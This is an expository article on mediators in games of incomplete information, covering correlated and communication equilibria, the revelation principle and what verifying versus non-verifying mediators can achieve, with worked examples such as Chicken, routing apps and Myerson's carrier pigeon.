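# Strong and weak mediators in games of incomplete information: what advice based on private reports can achieve

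## What is a mediator, and what makes one strong or weak?

In game theory, a mediator is a device that collects information from the players of a game and gives each of them private advice about what to do. A navigation app is one example. Drivers enter their destinations, and the app suggests a route to each driver that only she sees and that she is free to ignore. *Robust Mediators in Large Games* (Kearns, Pai and colleagues, 2015) gives routing apps as one example of a designer with very little power, because drivers may choose not to use the app or may mislead it, for instance by entering a false destination, to get a better route.

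Other cases are similar. The clearinghouses that assign young doctors to hospitals cannot stop a doctor and a hospital from making their own deal beforehand. *The power of mediators* (Fujii, 2025) gives the example of a volunteer coordinator who has to match tasks to people whose availability and abilities differ. The advice does not have to serve the public. *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (Dai and Merotto, 2026) describes software from the company RealPage that combined nonpublic data from competing landlords and recommended rents to them. Regulators have taken a growing interest in such pricing tools.

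### Games with private information

The setting for all of these is a Bayesian game. Each player has a type, which is her private information relevant to the game, such as a driver's destination, a firm's costs or a volunteer's free afternoons. John Harsanyi proposed this way of summarising private information in the late 1960s (Forges and Ray, 2024, *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*). A type profile lists one type for every player, and the common prior is a probability distribution over type profiles, known to every player. Once a player learns her own type, she uses the prior to work out how likely the others' types are. Two players can therefore have different beliefs only if they have different information. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, adopts the common prior on the view that differences in people's probability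 estimates should come from differences in their information and experience.

A strategy in such a game gives an action for each type a player might have. In a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy maximizes her expected payoff whatever her type, given the others' strategies and her beliefs about their types. If everyone knew everyone's type, the game would have complete information, and the ordinary Nash equilibrium would apply, in which each player's action is best against the others' actions.

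An invented example shows how much the two can differ. Ana and Ben leave the same suburb at the same time each morning. The highway takes 20 minutes if only one of them uses it and 40 if both do. Ana can also take a back road that takes 30 minutes whatever Ben does. Ben's type is his destination. When he goes into town, he has his own 30-minute back road, but when he goes to the airport, his only alternative to the highway takes an hour. Ana knows that he goes to the airport one day in four, but not on which days.

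In one Bayes-Nash equilibrium, Ana always takes the highway, and Ben joins her there only on airport days. Her trips average 25 minutes, which is less than the back road would take. On town days, Ben prefers 30 minutes on his back road to 40 on a shared highway. On airport days, they share the highway and both trips take 40 minutes. This could not happen in an equilibrium of the complete-information game, because Ana would know where Ben was going and would take her back road. An app with access to Ben's destination could also prevent it by sending Ana to the back road on airport days and to the highway on all others. Her average would fall to 22.5 minutes, and Ben's airport trips would take 20 minutes instead of 40.

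### Advice that players want to follow

The app's advice works in this example because neither driver would gain by ignoring it. Aumann first formulated this condition in general in 1974, as the correlated equilibrium, for games without private types. The game of Chicken gives an example. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or dare. Aumann's version has these payoffs, with the row player's first:

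| | Swerve | Dare |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Dare** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one player dares and gets 7, while the other swerves and gets 2. In the third, each player independently swerves with probability 2/3 and has an expected payoff of 4⅔.

Now suppose a mediator picks one of three pairs of actions, each with probability 1/3: both swerve, only the row player dares, or only the column player dares. The mediator tells each player only her own action. If the row player hears "swerve", the other player is equally likely to have heard "swerve" or "dare". Obeying then gives her an expected payoff of ½ × 6 + ½ × 2 = 4, while daring gives ½ × 7 + ½ × 0 = 3.5, so she obeys. If she hears "dare", she knows that the other player has heard "swerve", and she obeys because daring gives her 7 and swerving gives her 6. The same reasoning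 applies to the column player. Each player's expected payoff is 5, which is more than in the mixed equilibrium, and no lottery over the three Nash equilibria could give both players that much.

The general condition has the same form. Write *p*(*a*, *c*) for the probability that the mediator recommends *a* to a player and *c* to the others, and *u* for her payoff. Then, for every action *a* that she might hear and every alternative *b*,

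Σ *p*(*a*, *c*) *u*(*a*, *c*) ≥ Σ *p*(*a*, *c*) *u*(*b*, *c*),

where the sums run over everything the mediator might recommend to the others. In Chicken, the inequality for a player who hears "swerve" is 8/3 ≥ 7/3. These obedience conditions are linear in the probabilities, so a designer can look for the best distribution by linear programming. There is some slack left in the example: if the mediator recommends that both swerve half of the time, and picks each of the lopsided pairs a quarter of the time, both players expect 5.25. At that point a player who hears "swerve" is exactly indifferent between obeying and daring. If the mediator recommended that both swerve any more often, still splitting the rest evenly, she would dare.

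The advice works largely because it is private. If the mediator announced both recommendations aloud, a player who heard that both should swerve would dare instead, to get 7 rather than 6. When the advice is private, she swerves only because she cannot tell whether the other player is about to dare.

In some games, no advice helps. In Aumann's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 6 and the other player gets 0. Tossing a coin to decide who defects would give each player 3 on average. But a player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so a player advised to cooperate would never comply.

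Drivers may not bother to change roads to save a few seconds, and the theory can allow for that. *Fragmented Obedient Equilibria in Routing Games* (Wang and Anastasopoulos, 2026) studies navigation platforms that each try to minimise the total travel cost of their own users. A route that is good for a platform's users as a group can be bad for the driver who takes it. The model therefore lets a platform give advice only if no driver, knowing just her own recommendation, expects to save more than a tolerance ε by choosing another road. When ε is zero, this is Aumann's condition.

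### How play with a mediator runs

With private types, the mediator has to find something out before it can give useful advice. The standard order of play goes back to work by Roger Myerson and Françoise Forges in the 1980s. Dai and Merotto use it in a current form, and Kearns and colleagues add the right to stay out:

1. The mediator announces a rule and cannot change it afterwards. For every possible list of reports, the rule gives the probabilities with which the mediator will recommend each list of actions.
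2. Each player, knowing her own type, privately sends a report or opts out by sending none.
3. The mediator draws a list of recommendations according to the rule and tells each player who reported her own part of it.
4. Each player takes any action she likes.

If it is an equilibrium for everyone to report truthfully and then obey, the result is a communication equilibrium.

A mediator of this kind influences play only by choosing what to reveal to each player, based on the reports it receives. A recommendation is useful to a player because it reveals something about what the others are likely to do, as "dare" does in Chicken. The mediator lacks most of the tools that designers have elsewhere in economics. An auctioneer decides who gets the painting and what the buyer pays, but the mediator cannot pay or charge players, so the game's payoffs stay the same. It also cannot make anyone consult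 it or take a particular action.

### Strong and weak mediators

Kearns and colleagues distinguish weak from strong mediators by whether the mediator can verify a player's type. A player can report a false type to a weak mediator, but with a strong mediator she can only report truthfully or not report at all. The formal definitions extend the original game into a new one for each kind of mediator and list the choices a player has in it.

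In the weakly mediated game, a player of type *t* has two sorts of choice:

- She can opt in with a pair (*t′*, *f*). Here *t′* is the type she reports, which may or may not be *t*, and *f* is a plan that turns every recommendation she might receive into an action she will actually take.
- She can opt out with a pair (⊥, *a*), where ⊥ stands for "no report" and *a* is an action she picks without advice.

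In the strongly mediated game, the choices are these:

- She can opt in with a pair (⊤, *f*), where ⊤ means that the mediator learns her true type, and *f* is again any plan for using the recommendation.
- She can opt out with (⊥, *a*), exactly as before.

Her payoff is her expected payoff in the original game, averaged over the mediator's random draw. A player is truthful and obedient if she chooses (*t*, *f*) in the first game or (⊤, *f*) in the second, where *f* is the plan of doing whatever the mediator recommends.

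A player can always opt out or disregard the advice, but she can lie to the mediator only if it is weak. In a game with two types and two actions, where both types can take both actions, a player has ten options with a weak mediator (two reports times four plans, plus two ways of opting out) and six with a strong one. The four options she loses all involve a false report.

The plan *f* matters because a player may lie to get a recommendation that reveals useful information. For example, a driver who enters a false destination can learn from the app's route which roads are likely to be clear, then use that information to choose a route to her real destination. Game theorists call this a double deviation because she both lies about her type and departs from the recommendation.

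Suppose the app cannot check where Ben is going and uses the rule above. On a town day he enters "airport", the app sends Ana to her back road, and Ben has the highway to himself. His trip takes 20 minutes instead of the 30 it would take on his own back road. He will do this every town day, so Ana soon learns nothing from his report. A strong mediator can verify his destination, so he cannot lie about it, but he can still opt out, and whether the rule works depends on what the app does then. If it sends Ana to the back road whenever Ben opts out, he will opt out every town day and take the highway. If it sends her to the highway, opting out doesn't help him on town days and makes his trip 20 minutes longer on airport days, so he has no reason to do it.

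With a weak mediator, the option to opt out gives a player nothing extra if the designer treats silence as a report of some fixed type. She could achieve the same result by claiming to be that type and ignoring the advice. Opting out matters more with a strong mediator, because it is the only way she can hide what she knows.

Kearns and colleagues give two examples of settings where verification is realistic: financial markets, where a firm may face legal penalties for misrepresenting relevant facts, and organ matching, where a clearinghouse can test blood types. Fujii adds the case of a mediator that knows the types in advance. This mediator is slightly more powerful than the definition of a strong mediator requires, because players can no longer conceal anything by staying away from it. Forges and Ray describe an omniscient mediator, which may even know facts about payoffs that no player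 has learned.

### Power over information and power over actions

Kearns and colleagues use "strong" and "weak" to refer only to what the mediator can find out. But the words also suggest how much it can make people do, and the literature has used them in both senses. Rogers and Roth (2013), in *Asymptotically Truthful Equilibrium Selection in Large Congestion Games*, call a mediator that players cannot lie to "weak", because players may stay out or disregard its suggestions. Both also co-wrote the 2015 paper, which calls the same sort of mediator strong. An earlier version of that work, Kearns, Pai and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanism Design in Large Games*, avoided the ambiguity by using the term "recommender mechanisms". Cummings, Kearns and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy and Truthful Equilibrium Selection for Aggregative Games*, follow the 2015 usage and describe a weak mediator as one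 that can only listen and give advice.

A mediator can have power over information without power over actions, or the other way round. Cummings and colleagues contrast their mediators with some that have power over actions. Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz studied mediators that can enforce the actions they choose for players who join, in games where the types are not secret. Itai Ashlagi and co-authors let players hand over control in the same way but also let them lie about their types, so the mediator has power over actions but not over information. A strong mediator instead learns the true type of everyone who opts in but can't make them follow its advice. Knowing types doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma, because there are none to learn and each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. A mediator that acted for both players could toss the coin and carry out the result.

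## What can a mediator achieve when players can lie to it?

Ben ruined the app's advice by entering "airport" every day to clear the highway for himself. The app can prevent this without checking whether his reports are true. After a report of "airport", it tosses a coin and sends Ana to her back road only if the coin lands heads. It tells Ben to take the highway either way, and he does not see the coin. If he lies on a town day, the highway is empty only half the time and his trip averages 30 minutes. His own back road also takes 30 minutes, so he has no reason to lie.

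Ana has good reason to obey. When the app recommends the back road, she knows that Ben is on the highway, and when it recommends the highway, he probably isn't. Her trips average 23.75 minutes, halfway between the 25 she has with no app and the 22.5 she would have if the app could check where Ben was going. Ben's airport trips average 30 minutes instead of 40. The app cannot use a coin that gives him a better than even chance of an empty highway, because he would then go back to lying on town days.

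### Honesty and obedience together

Myerson and Forges worked out which recommendation rules a mediator can use when players may lie to it. Myerson's 1982 paper concerned a principal who coordinates several agents without seeing their types or actions, as Gan, Han and colleagues (2022) explain in *Optimal Coordination in Generalized Principal-Agent Problems*. Forges (1986), in *An approach to communication equilibria*, studied communication devices in general, meaning anything that takes a message from each player and returns a private output to each, with fixed probabilities. Both approaches lead to the concept of communication equilibrium.

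Myerson's Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), separates two problems that a mediator's rule has to solve. Players need a reason to share what they know (adverse selection) and a reason to take the recommended action when nobody can monitor them (moral hazard).

The formal condition covers both at once. Take one player, and write *t* for her type and *s* for the types of the others. Let *π*(*s* | *t*) be the probability she gives to *s* once she knows her own type. Let *μ*(*a*, *c* | *t*, *s*) be the probability that the mediator, after reports *t* and *s*, recommends *a* to her and *c* to the others, and let *u* be her payoff. The rule *μ* is a communication equilibrium if, for every player,

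Σ *π*(*s* | *t*) *μ*(*a*, *c* | *t*, *s*) *u*(*a*, *c*; *t*, *s*) ≥ Σ *π*(*s* | *t*) *μ*(*a*, *c* | *t′*, *s*) *u*(*f*(*a*), *c*; *t*, *s*)

for every true type *t*, every report *t′* and every plan *f* that turns recommendations into actions. The sums run over *s*, *a* and *c*. Gerardi and Myerson (2005), in *Sequential Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Communication*, state the condition in this form.

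The left side is the player's expected payoff when she and everyone else are truthful and obedient. The right side is her expected payoff if she instead reports *t′* and does *f*(*a*) whenever she hears *a*. Her false report changes what the mediator recommends, but her beliefs and payoffs still depend on her real type. Setting *t′* = *t* gives the pure obedience conditions, and setting *f*(*a*) = *a* for every *a* gives the pure honesty conditions. If each player has only one possible type, the condition reduces to Aumann's correlated equilibrium, as Myerson shows in *Bayesian equilibrium and incentive-compatibility*. Letting players opt out adds no further inequality as long as the mediator treats silence as a report of some type.

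It is tempting to check honesty and obedience one at a time, but a rule can pass both tests and still fail. Suppose a parade goes down Main Street or River Street with equal probability. The organiser knows which, doesn't care where anyone else goes, and reports the route honestly to a mediator. Dana is either a spectator, who wants to be on the parade's street, or a commuter, who wants to be on the other one. She gets 1 for ending up where she wants to be and 0 otherwise. The mediator sends self-declared spectators to the parade, and picks a street for self-declared commuters by tossing a coin. If Dana is a commuter, her expected payoffs are these:

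| Dana's report | Obeys | Takes the other street |
|---|---|---|
| "Commuter" | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| "Spectator" | 0 | 1 |

If she reports honestly, she gains nothing by disobeying. If she lies and obeys, she walks into the parade. If she lies and does the opposite of what she is told, she avoids it every time. A designer who tested for honesty while assuming obedience would miss this double deviation.

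### The revelation principle

So far the mediator has only asked players for their types and recommended actions to them. By the revelation principle, no other way of communicating can bring about outcomes that this format cannot, even if players hint, haggle, speak in code or pass notes through friends. *Interacting mechanisms* (Forges, Koessler and Salamanca, 2024) describes Myerson's 1982 paper as best known for its version of this result. Several economists, including Myerson, had already found the principle independently. The 1982 version covers players who have both private information and actions of their own to choose.

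Here is the proof for games in which players first communicate and then each act once.

1. Take any communication system and any Bayes-Nash equilibrium of the game that players play with it. Each player's strategy has two parts. One fixes what she sends, given her type. The other fixes what she does, given her type, what she sent and what she got back. Either part may involve chance.
2. Build a mediator that asks every player for her type. It works out the messages that players of the reported types would have sent, running any lotteries on their behalf, and feeds these into a copy of the old system. Then it works out what each player would have done with the system's reply, and privately recommends that action to her.
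3. If everyone is truthful and obedient, every type profile leads to the same probabilities of actions as before. The outcome has not changed.
4. Now suppose that some player of type *t* could gain by reporting *t′* and applying a plan *f* to the recommendation. She could have done the same in the old system: send what type *t′* would have sent, work out what type *t′* would have done with the reply, and apply *f* to that action. The other players' behaviour would have been the same, and so would her gain.
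5. The old strategies were an equilibrium, so no such gain exists. Truthfulness and obedience are therefore an equilibrium with the new mediator.

The new mediator tells each player's lies for her. In Myerson's words, "nobody can gain by lying to himself or disobeying his own optimal strategy." Each player also learns less than before, because she now hears only the action she would have taken after the system's reply, rather than the whole reply. This removes some ways of deviating and adds none.

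The old system may involve any number of rounds of conversation. With several rounds, a "message" in the proof is a player's complete plan for how to talk, and a "reply" is everything the player has heard by the end. The proof needs more care when players act more than once, or when some combinations of types are impossible and advice has to make sense even after an unexpected event.

The principle reduces a question about every possible form of communication to a question about a single family of inequalities. It doesn't guarantee that players will be honest, because honesty is one equilibrium and there may be others. For example, if everyone ignores the mediator, nobody has a reason to report anything in particular. The principle also assumes that the mediator follows its announced rule and keeps each report confidential.

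### Finding the best rule

Like Aumann's obedience conditions, these inequalities are linear in the mediator's probabilities *μ*, because the beliefs *π* and the payoffs *u* are fixed numbers. The requirements that the probabilities be nonnegative and add up to one are also linear. In a game with finitely many types and actions, the rules that satisfy all these conditions therefore form a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape that usually has many more than three dimensions. The expected payoffs that players can get under these rules also form a convex polytope.

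Convexity means that any mixture of two workable rules also works, with the mediator secretly tossing a coin to choose between them. If players would obey either rule when they knew which was in force, they will also obey when they don't know, because knowing less gives them no new ways to profit. The set is never empty, since the mediator can always reproduce a Bayes-Nash equilibrium of the original game. The Bayes-Nash equilibria themselves need not form a convex set, because each player's expected payoff multiplies probabilities that different players choose, which makes the equilibrium conditions non-linear.

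A designer who wants to maximize one player's payoff, or any weighted sum of payoffs, can therefore use linear programming again. The solution is the best direct question-and-answer rule, and Myerson (1987), in *Incentive Constraints and Optimal Communication Systems*, concludes from the revelation principle that no equilibrium of any communication system does better.

A player with ten actions has 10¹⁰ plans *f* for turning recommendations into actions, and each plan gives an inequality for every pair of a true and a reported type. The designer can use far fewer inequalities, because a player who has lied can choose her best response to each recommendation separately. The designer adds one auxiliary variable for each recommendation and requires it to be at least as large as the payoff from each of the ten possible responses. The payoff from honesty must then be at least the sum of the ten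 variables. This gives 101 inequalities for each pair of types instead of 10¹⁰.

### A sender and a receiver

In the smallest interesting case, one player has all the information and the other makes the only decision. The sender is of type a or type b with equal probability. The receiver does not know which, and picks x, y or z. The payoffs are as follows, with the sender's first:

| | x | y | z |
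|---|---|---|---|
| **Type a** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 | −1, 0 |
| **Type b** | 1, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |

The receiver prefers to play x against type a and z against type b. With no information he plays y, because it gives him 2 for certain, while x and z would each give him 1.5 on average. Type a then gets 0 and type b gets 2.

Full disclosure would give the receiver 3, but a mediator that cannot check reports cannot achieve it, because type b would lie. If she reported honestly, the receiver would choose z and she would get 0. She could get 1 by claiming to be type a, since the receiver would then choose x.

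The mediator therefore has to recommend y some of the time. Suppose it never recommends z after a report of "a" or x after a report of "b". Let *α* be the probability that it recommends y after "a", and *β* the probability that it recommends y after "b". The receiver gets 3 whenever he hears x or z and 2 whenever he hears y, so his expected payoff is 3 − (*α* + *β*)/2. The mediator wants both probabilities to be small, but two conditions stand in the way:

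- Type b must not gain by claiming to be type a. Honesty gives her 2*β* and lying gives her (1 − *α*) + 2*α*, so *β* must be at least (1 + *α*)/2.
- The receiver must be willing to play y when he hears it. If y came mostly from type b, he would switch to z. Playing y gives him 2, and playing z gives him three times the probability that he is facing type b. That probability must therefore be at most 2/3, which means that *α* must be at least *β*/2.

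The smallest probabilities that satisfy both conditions are *α* = 1/3 and *β* = 2/3. They give this rule:

| Report | Recommend x | Recommend y | Recommend z |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a" | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| "b" | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The receiver expects 3 − ½ = 2.5. Neither player can combine a lie with disobedience here, because the sender has no action to choose and the receiver has nothing to report. The whole list of checks is therefore short:

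| Player | Payoff if truthful or obedient | Payoff from deviating |
|---|---|---|
| Sender of type a | 4/3 | −1/3 by claiming "b" |
| Sender of type b | 4/3 | 4/3 by claiming "a" |
| Receiver who hears x | 3 | 2 from y, 0 from z |
| Receiver who hears y | 2 | 1 from x, 2 from z |
| Receiver who hears z | 3 | 0 from x, 2 from y |

No player gains by deviating, although two deviations leave the deviator's payoff unchanged. A designer can break these ties by having the mediator recommend y one percentage point more often after either report. Type b then strictly prefers to be honest, the receiver strictly prefers to obey, and the receiver's payoff falls only from 2.5 to 2.49.

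It remains to rule out that recommending the "wrong" extremes now and then could do better. Write *x*(a) for the probability of recommending x after a report of "a", and so on. Twice the receiver's payoff is

3*x*(a) + 2*y*(a) + 2*y*(b) + 3*z*(b).

Under any workable rule, type b's honesty makes *x*(b) + 2*y*(b) − *x*(a) − 2*y*(a) at least zero, and the receiver's refusal to swap y for z makes 2*y*(a) − *y*(b) at least zero. Adding both to the expression above cannot make it smaller, and the total is

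2*x*(a) + 2*y*(a) + *x*(b) + 3*y*(b) + 3*z*(b).

The probabilities after each report add up to one, so the terms for "a" total at most 2 and the terms for "b" total at most 3. Twice the receiver's payoff is therefore at most 5, so no rule can give him more than 2.5. By the revelation principle, the same limit applies to any other way of communicating.

The sum also has an economic interpretation. In Myerson's terms, one type "jeopardizes" another when she would like to pass herself off as that other type. Here type b jeopardizes type a. Each outcome that the mediator gives type a therefore carries a penalty equal to what type b would get from it, because the more type b likes that outcome, the more the mediator has to offer her for telling the truth. After a report of "a", the penalty is 2 for action y and only 1 for x, even though y looks harmless.

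### The pigeon that gets lost

The game comes from Myerson's *Communication, correlated equilibria and incentive compatibility* (1994), which uses a carrier pigeon in place of the mediator. A blog post, *An Example Where Imperfect Message Transmission Helps* (2007), gives the same payoffs. The sender chooses whether to release a pigeon. If every pigeon arrives, communication fails and the receiver always plays y. If hunters shoot down half of the pigeons, there is an equilibrium in which type a releases a pigeon, type b does not, and the receiver plays x if a pigeon arrives and y otherwise.

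Because some pigeons are lost, a receiver who sees none cannot tell whether the sender is of type b or is of type a and her pigeon was lost. The chance that he faces type b is exactly 2/3, so he is still willing to play y. Type b gets 2 by keeping her pigeon at home and would get only 1.5 on average by releasing it. If more than half of the pigeons got through, the chance of type b when no pigeon arrives would rise above 2/3, and the receiver would switch to z.

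The construction in the proof of the revelation principle turns the pigeon into a mediator. It asks the sender for her type, recommends x or y with equal probability after "a", and always recommends y after "b". The pigeon and the receiver's best rule compare as follows:

| | Type a gets | Type b gets | Sender's average | Receiver gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Pigeon that arrives half the time | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
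| Receiver's best rule | 4/3 | 4/3 | 4/3 | 2.5 |

Adding up the constraints in the same way shows that no rule gives the sender more than 1.5 on average, so the pigeon is the best system for her. The mediator can reach any compromise between the last two rows by mixing their rules. No rule improves on any of these mixtures for both players at once.

Type b gets 4/3 under the receiver's best rule, but she would get 2 without a mediator. Staying silent does not help her if the mediator treats silence as a report of "b", because it still advises the receiver and she still gets 4/3.

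In *Noisy talk*, Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) trace the idea that an unreliable channel can improve communication to the pigeon story in Myerson's 1991 textbook, *Game Theory*, but the effect appears in earlier work. Forges published a game in 1985 in which the sender gains nothing by talking directly to the receiver, but a mediator can help both. Myerson (1987) analyzes another sender-receiver game, which he credits to Farrell, in which the sender also can't communicate anything of substance without noise.

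### Why noise helps

Noise only destroys information on an ordinary telephone line, but it can help people whose interests differ communicate, because they may convey nothing without it. In the game above, type b won't identify herself if the receiver is sure to use the truth against her. The mediator protects her by giving some senders of both types the same recommendation, y. The receiver learns less than he would like, but the sender has no reason to deceive him.

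The sender cannot produce this noise herself. If one message led to x and another to y, type a would always send the first, since x gives her 2 and y gives her 0, but the scheme requires her to face a one-third chance of y. The receiver cannot credibly promise to play y after learning that the sender is type b, because z is then better for him. The mediator can randomize as the scheme requires because it fixed its probabilities in advance and has no stake in the result.

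A mediator can also help when the sender strictly prefers honesty, unlike type b here, who is on the verge of lying. Blume, Lai and Lim (2024), in *Mediated Talk*, construct a game with two equally likely states in which the mediator passes the sender's message on with probability 1/3 and otherwise picks one of the two messages at random. If she reports honestly, the receiver hears the true state two-thirds of the time. This is enough to move him off his safe action, but not to make him choose the action that the sender dislikes. The sender's expected payoff rises from 2 to 4⅓, and the receiver's from 7 to 7⅓. Lying to the mediator would give the sender only 3⅔.

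They also point to a similar, well-known method that Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for surveys about sensitive subjects such as drug use or tax evasion. Each person first rolls a die in private, and the roll determines whether they answer the sensitive question or its opposite. A "yes" then proves little about the person who gave it, but a researcher who knows the odds of the die can still estimate how common the behaviour is.

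A mediator can also add noise by sometimes not recommending a trade that would benefit both traders. In an example from Myerson's Nobel lecture, a seller values an object at $0 or $80, and a buyer values it at $100 or $20, each with equal probability. The traders accept any recommended trade that leaves neither of them worse off. If the mediator always recommends the price halfway between the reported values, a seller who values the object at $0 expects a profit of $30 if he says so and $45 if he claims $80. The mediator can remove this incentive to lie by recommending a trade only five times in six when one trader reports being eager (a value of $0 for the seller or $100 for the buyer) and the other reluctant, at a price that leaves the reluctant trader with no profit. The seller then expects $33.33 whether he lies or not, but in one case out of twelve, two people who could both have gained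 from a trade don't trade.

This plan works only if the mediator keeps each player's report secret from the other. A seller who found out that the buyer was eager could make $50 by being honest, but five-sixths of $80, or about $67, by pretending to be reluctant. He tells the truth only because he doesn't know whether the buyer is eager.

Noise does not help in every game. *The Bounds of Mediated Communication* (Corrao and Dai, 2026) studies senders who want the same thing whatever the facts are, such as a seller who only wants to sell. No report can give such a sender better results on average than another, because she would then always make that report. In the paper's model, this means that the receiver's belief and the sender's payoff must be uncorrelated. The mediator can achieve this by sometimes sending a message that hurts the sender, which makes the messages that help her credible.

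One of their examples is a platform that passes on what a seller reports about a product. Suppose a laptop suits designers with probability 1/5 and gamers otherwise. Two gamers and one designer are looking at it, and each buys if the chance that it suits her is at least 1/3. Without further information only the gamers buy. That makes two sales, and the seller cannot do better by talking to the buyers directly. Now let the platform use three labels:

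| Seller's report | "For gamers" (2 sales) | "For either" (3 sales) | "For designers" (1 sale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suits gamers | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Suits designers | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

After "for either", the chance that the laptop suits designers is exactly 1/3, so all three buy. Both reports lead to 2⅓ sales on average, so the seller gains nothing by lying. The label "for designers" leads to one fewer sale than saying nothing, but without it she would always report that the laptop suits designers, and "for either" would persuade nobody. Corrao and Dai show that a mediator helps in games of this kind only when some beliefs raise the sender's payoff and others lower it, with a favourable belief fairly close to the prior and an unfavourable one further from it on the same side.

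The noise can be the same for every report. *Noisy talk* considers an expert who knows a number between 0 and 1 and advises a decision maker, but wants a somewhat higher decision than the decision maker does. With a fixed probability, the decision maker receives a random message instead of the expert's. With quadratic payoffs and every number equally likely, a small amount of this noise raises welfare for almost every size of the expert's bias, and the right amount does as well as the best possible mediator. Because of the noise, some messages that usually mean "low" come from experts with high numbers. The decision maker therefore chooses a higher decision after receiving such a message, which gives an expert with a low number less reason to exaggerate.

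In some games, the mediator needs to randomize after reports that honest players would never send. Milchtaich (2014), in *Implementability of Correlated and Communication Equilibrium Outcomes in Incomplete Information Games*, discusses a three-player game in which two of the players have two types each, and one of the four combinations of types is impossible. The desired outcome assigns a single action to each possible combination, yet no deterministic rule can get honest reports. If the mediator simply asks for types, it can use a lottery only after the impossible combination is reported. That report occurs only if somebody has lied, and the lottery makes such a lie unattractive.

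## What more can it achieve when it can check what players report?

Much of the noise in these rules is there only to stop players from lying, so a mediator that can check reports doesn't need it. In the three-player game that Milchtaich discusses, for example, such a mediator can recommend the desired action for each combination of types without a lottery.

To find out what such a mediator can achieve, take the definition of communication equilibrium and delete every inequality that involves a false report. Only obedience remains. In the same notation as before, a rule *μ* is a Bayesian solution if

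Σ *π*(*s* | *t*) *μ*(*a*, *c* | *t*, *s*) *u*(*a*, *c*; *t*, *s*) ≥ Σ *π*(*s* | *t*) *μ*(*a*, *c* | *t*, *s*) *u*(*b*, *c*; *t*, *s*)

for every player, every type *t*, every recommendation *a* and every alternative action *b*. The sums run over *s* and *c*. Fujii considers this the natural condition when the mediator can verify reports or knows the types in advance. A player can still disobey, and she still draws conclusions about the others from the advice she gets, but she can no longer influence that advice by lying.

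Every communication equilibrium is a Bayesian solution, because the conditions for a Bayesian solution are the conditions for a communication equilibrium with *t′* = *t*. The converse is false, as the game with a sender and a receiver shows. The sender's payoffs from x, y and z are 2, 0 and −1 for type a, and 1, 2 and 0 for type b, while the receiver does best by playing x against type a and z against type b.

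With verified types, the mediator can recommend that. The receiver is willing to obey, the sender has no action to choose, and the receiver gets 3. With a weak mediator he gets at most 2.5, because the mediator has to keep type b from lying.

The receiver's gain comes partly at the sender's expense. Type a now gets 2 instead of 4/3, but type b gets 0 instead of 4/3, so the sender's average falls from 4/3 to 1. A mediator that wanted to help the sender would have no use for verification here. Twice her average payoff is

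2*x*(a) − *z*(a) + *x*(b) + 2*y*(b),

where *x*(a) is again the probability of recommending x to the receiver when the sender is of type a, and so on. The receiver obeys y only if 2*y*(a) − *y*(b) is at least zero. Adding this to the expression gives at most 3, so the sender's average is at most 1.5, which the unreliable pigeon already achieved.

The same kind of sum shows that the receiver's payoff plus one and a half times the sender's average payoff is at most 4.5. The pigeon reaches this limit with 1.5 for the sender and 2.25 for the receiver, and full disclosure reaches it with 1 and 3. A strong mediator can reach every point in between by mixing the two. A weak mediator can get only a third of the way from the pigeon to full disclosure before type b starts to lie.

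Verification also makes some bad outcomes possible. If the mediator recommends z whenever the sender is type b and half the time when the sender is type a, the receiver still obeys, and the sender's average payoff falls to 0.25. A weak mediator could not do this either, because type b would again claim to be type a.

### Players who stay silent

A Bayesian solution assumes that the mediator uses the sender's true type whether she cooperates or not. The strong mediator that Kearns and colleagues define learns it only if she comes forward, so its rule must also cover silence. Write *μ*(*c* | ⊥, *s*) for the probability that it recommends *c* to the others when she sends no report. She then has no reason to opt out if, for each of her types *t*, her payoff from taking part and obeying is at least

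Σ *π*(*s* | *t*) *μ*(*c* | ⊥, *s*) *u*(*b*, *c*; *t*, *s*)

for every action *b* she might take without advice. The sums run over *s* and *c*.

In the sender-receiver game, type a gets 2 by coming forward and type b gets 0. Silence gives them these payoffs, depending on what the mediator then recommends:

| Advice to the receiver after silence | Type a gets | Type b gets |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 1 |
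| y | 0 | 2 |
| z | −1 | 0 |

If the mediator recommends z after silence, neither type gains by staying silent. Any chance of x or y would tempt type b not to report. She is indifferent between reporting and staying silent under this rule, but the mediator can make reporting strictly better for her by recommending y one time in a hundred after verifying either type. She then gets 0.02 by reporting, and the receiver's payoff falls only to 2.99.

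This works because z is the worst action for both types. The mediator doesn't know which type is staying silent, so it needs a response that deters both. Strausz (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information*, calls such a response a type-independent bad outcome. One is always available when the sender's preferences do not depend on her type, as with a seller who only wants to sell. A designer who can impose large fines also has one, but a mediator cannot impose fines.

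Sometimes no response to silence deters every type from staying silent. Suppose each type wants the receiver to mistake her for the other. Type a gets 0 from action x, 1 from y and 2 from z, while type b gets 2, 1 and 0. Full disclosure gives both types 0. Whatever lottery over actions follows silence, the two types' expected payoffs add up to 2, so at least one of them gets 1 or more by saying nothing. Full disclosure is still a Bayesian solution, and a mediator that knew the type in advance could bring it about, but not one that has to wait for the sender to come forward.

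In other games, the mediator could deter silence only with advice that nobody would follow. For example, if the receiver had a fourth action that was terrible for everyone, including himself, the mediator could threaten to recommend it after silence. The definition of equilibrium would allow this threat because nobody is silent on the equilibrium path, so the receiver never hears the advice. If he did hear it, he would ignore it, though a mediator that could act for him could carry out the threat. The threat to recommend z is more credible because the receiver also hears z whenever a verified type b reports, and he can't tell the two situations apart.

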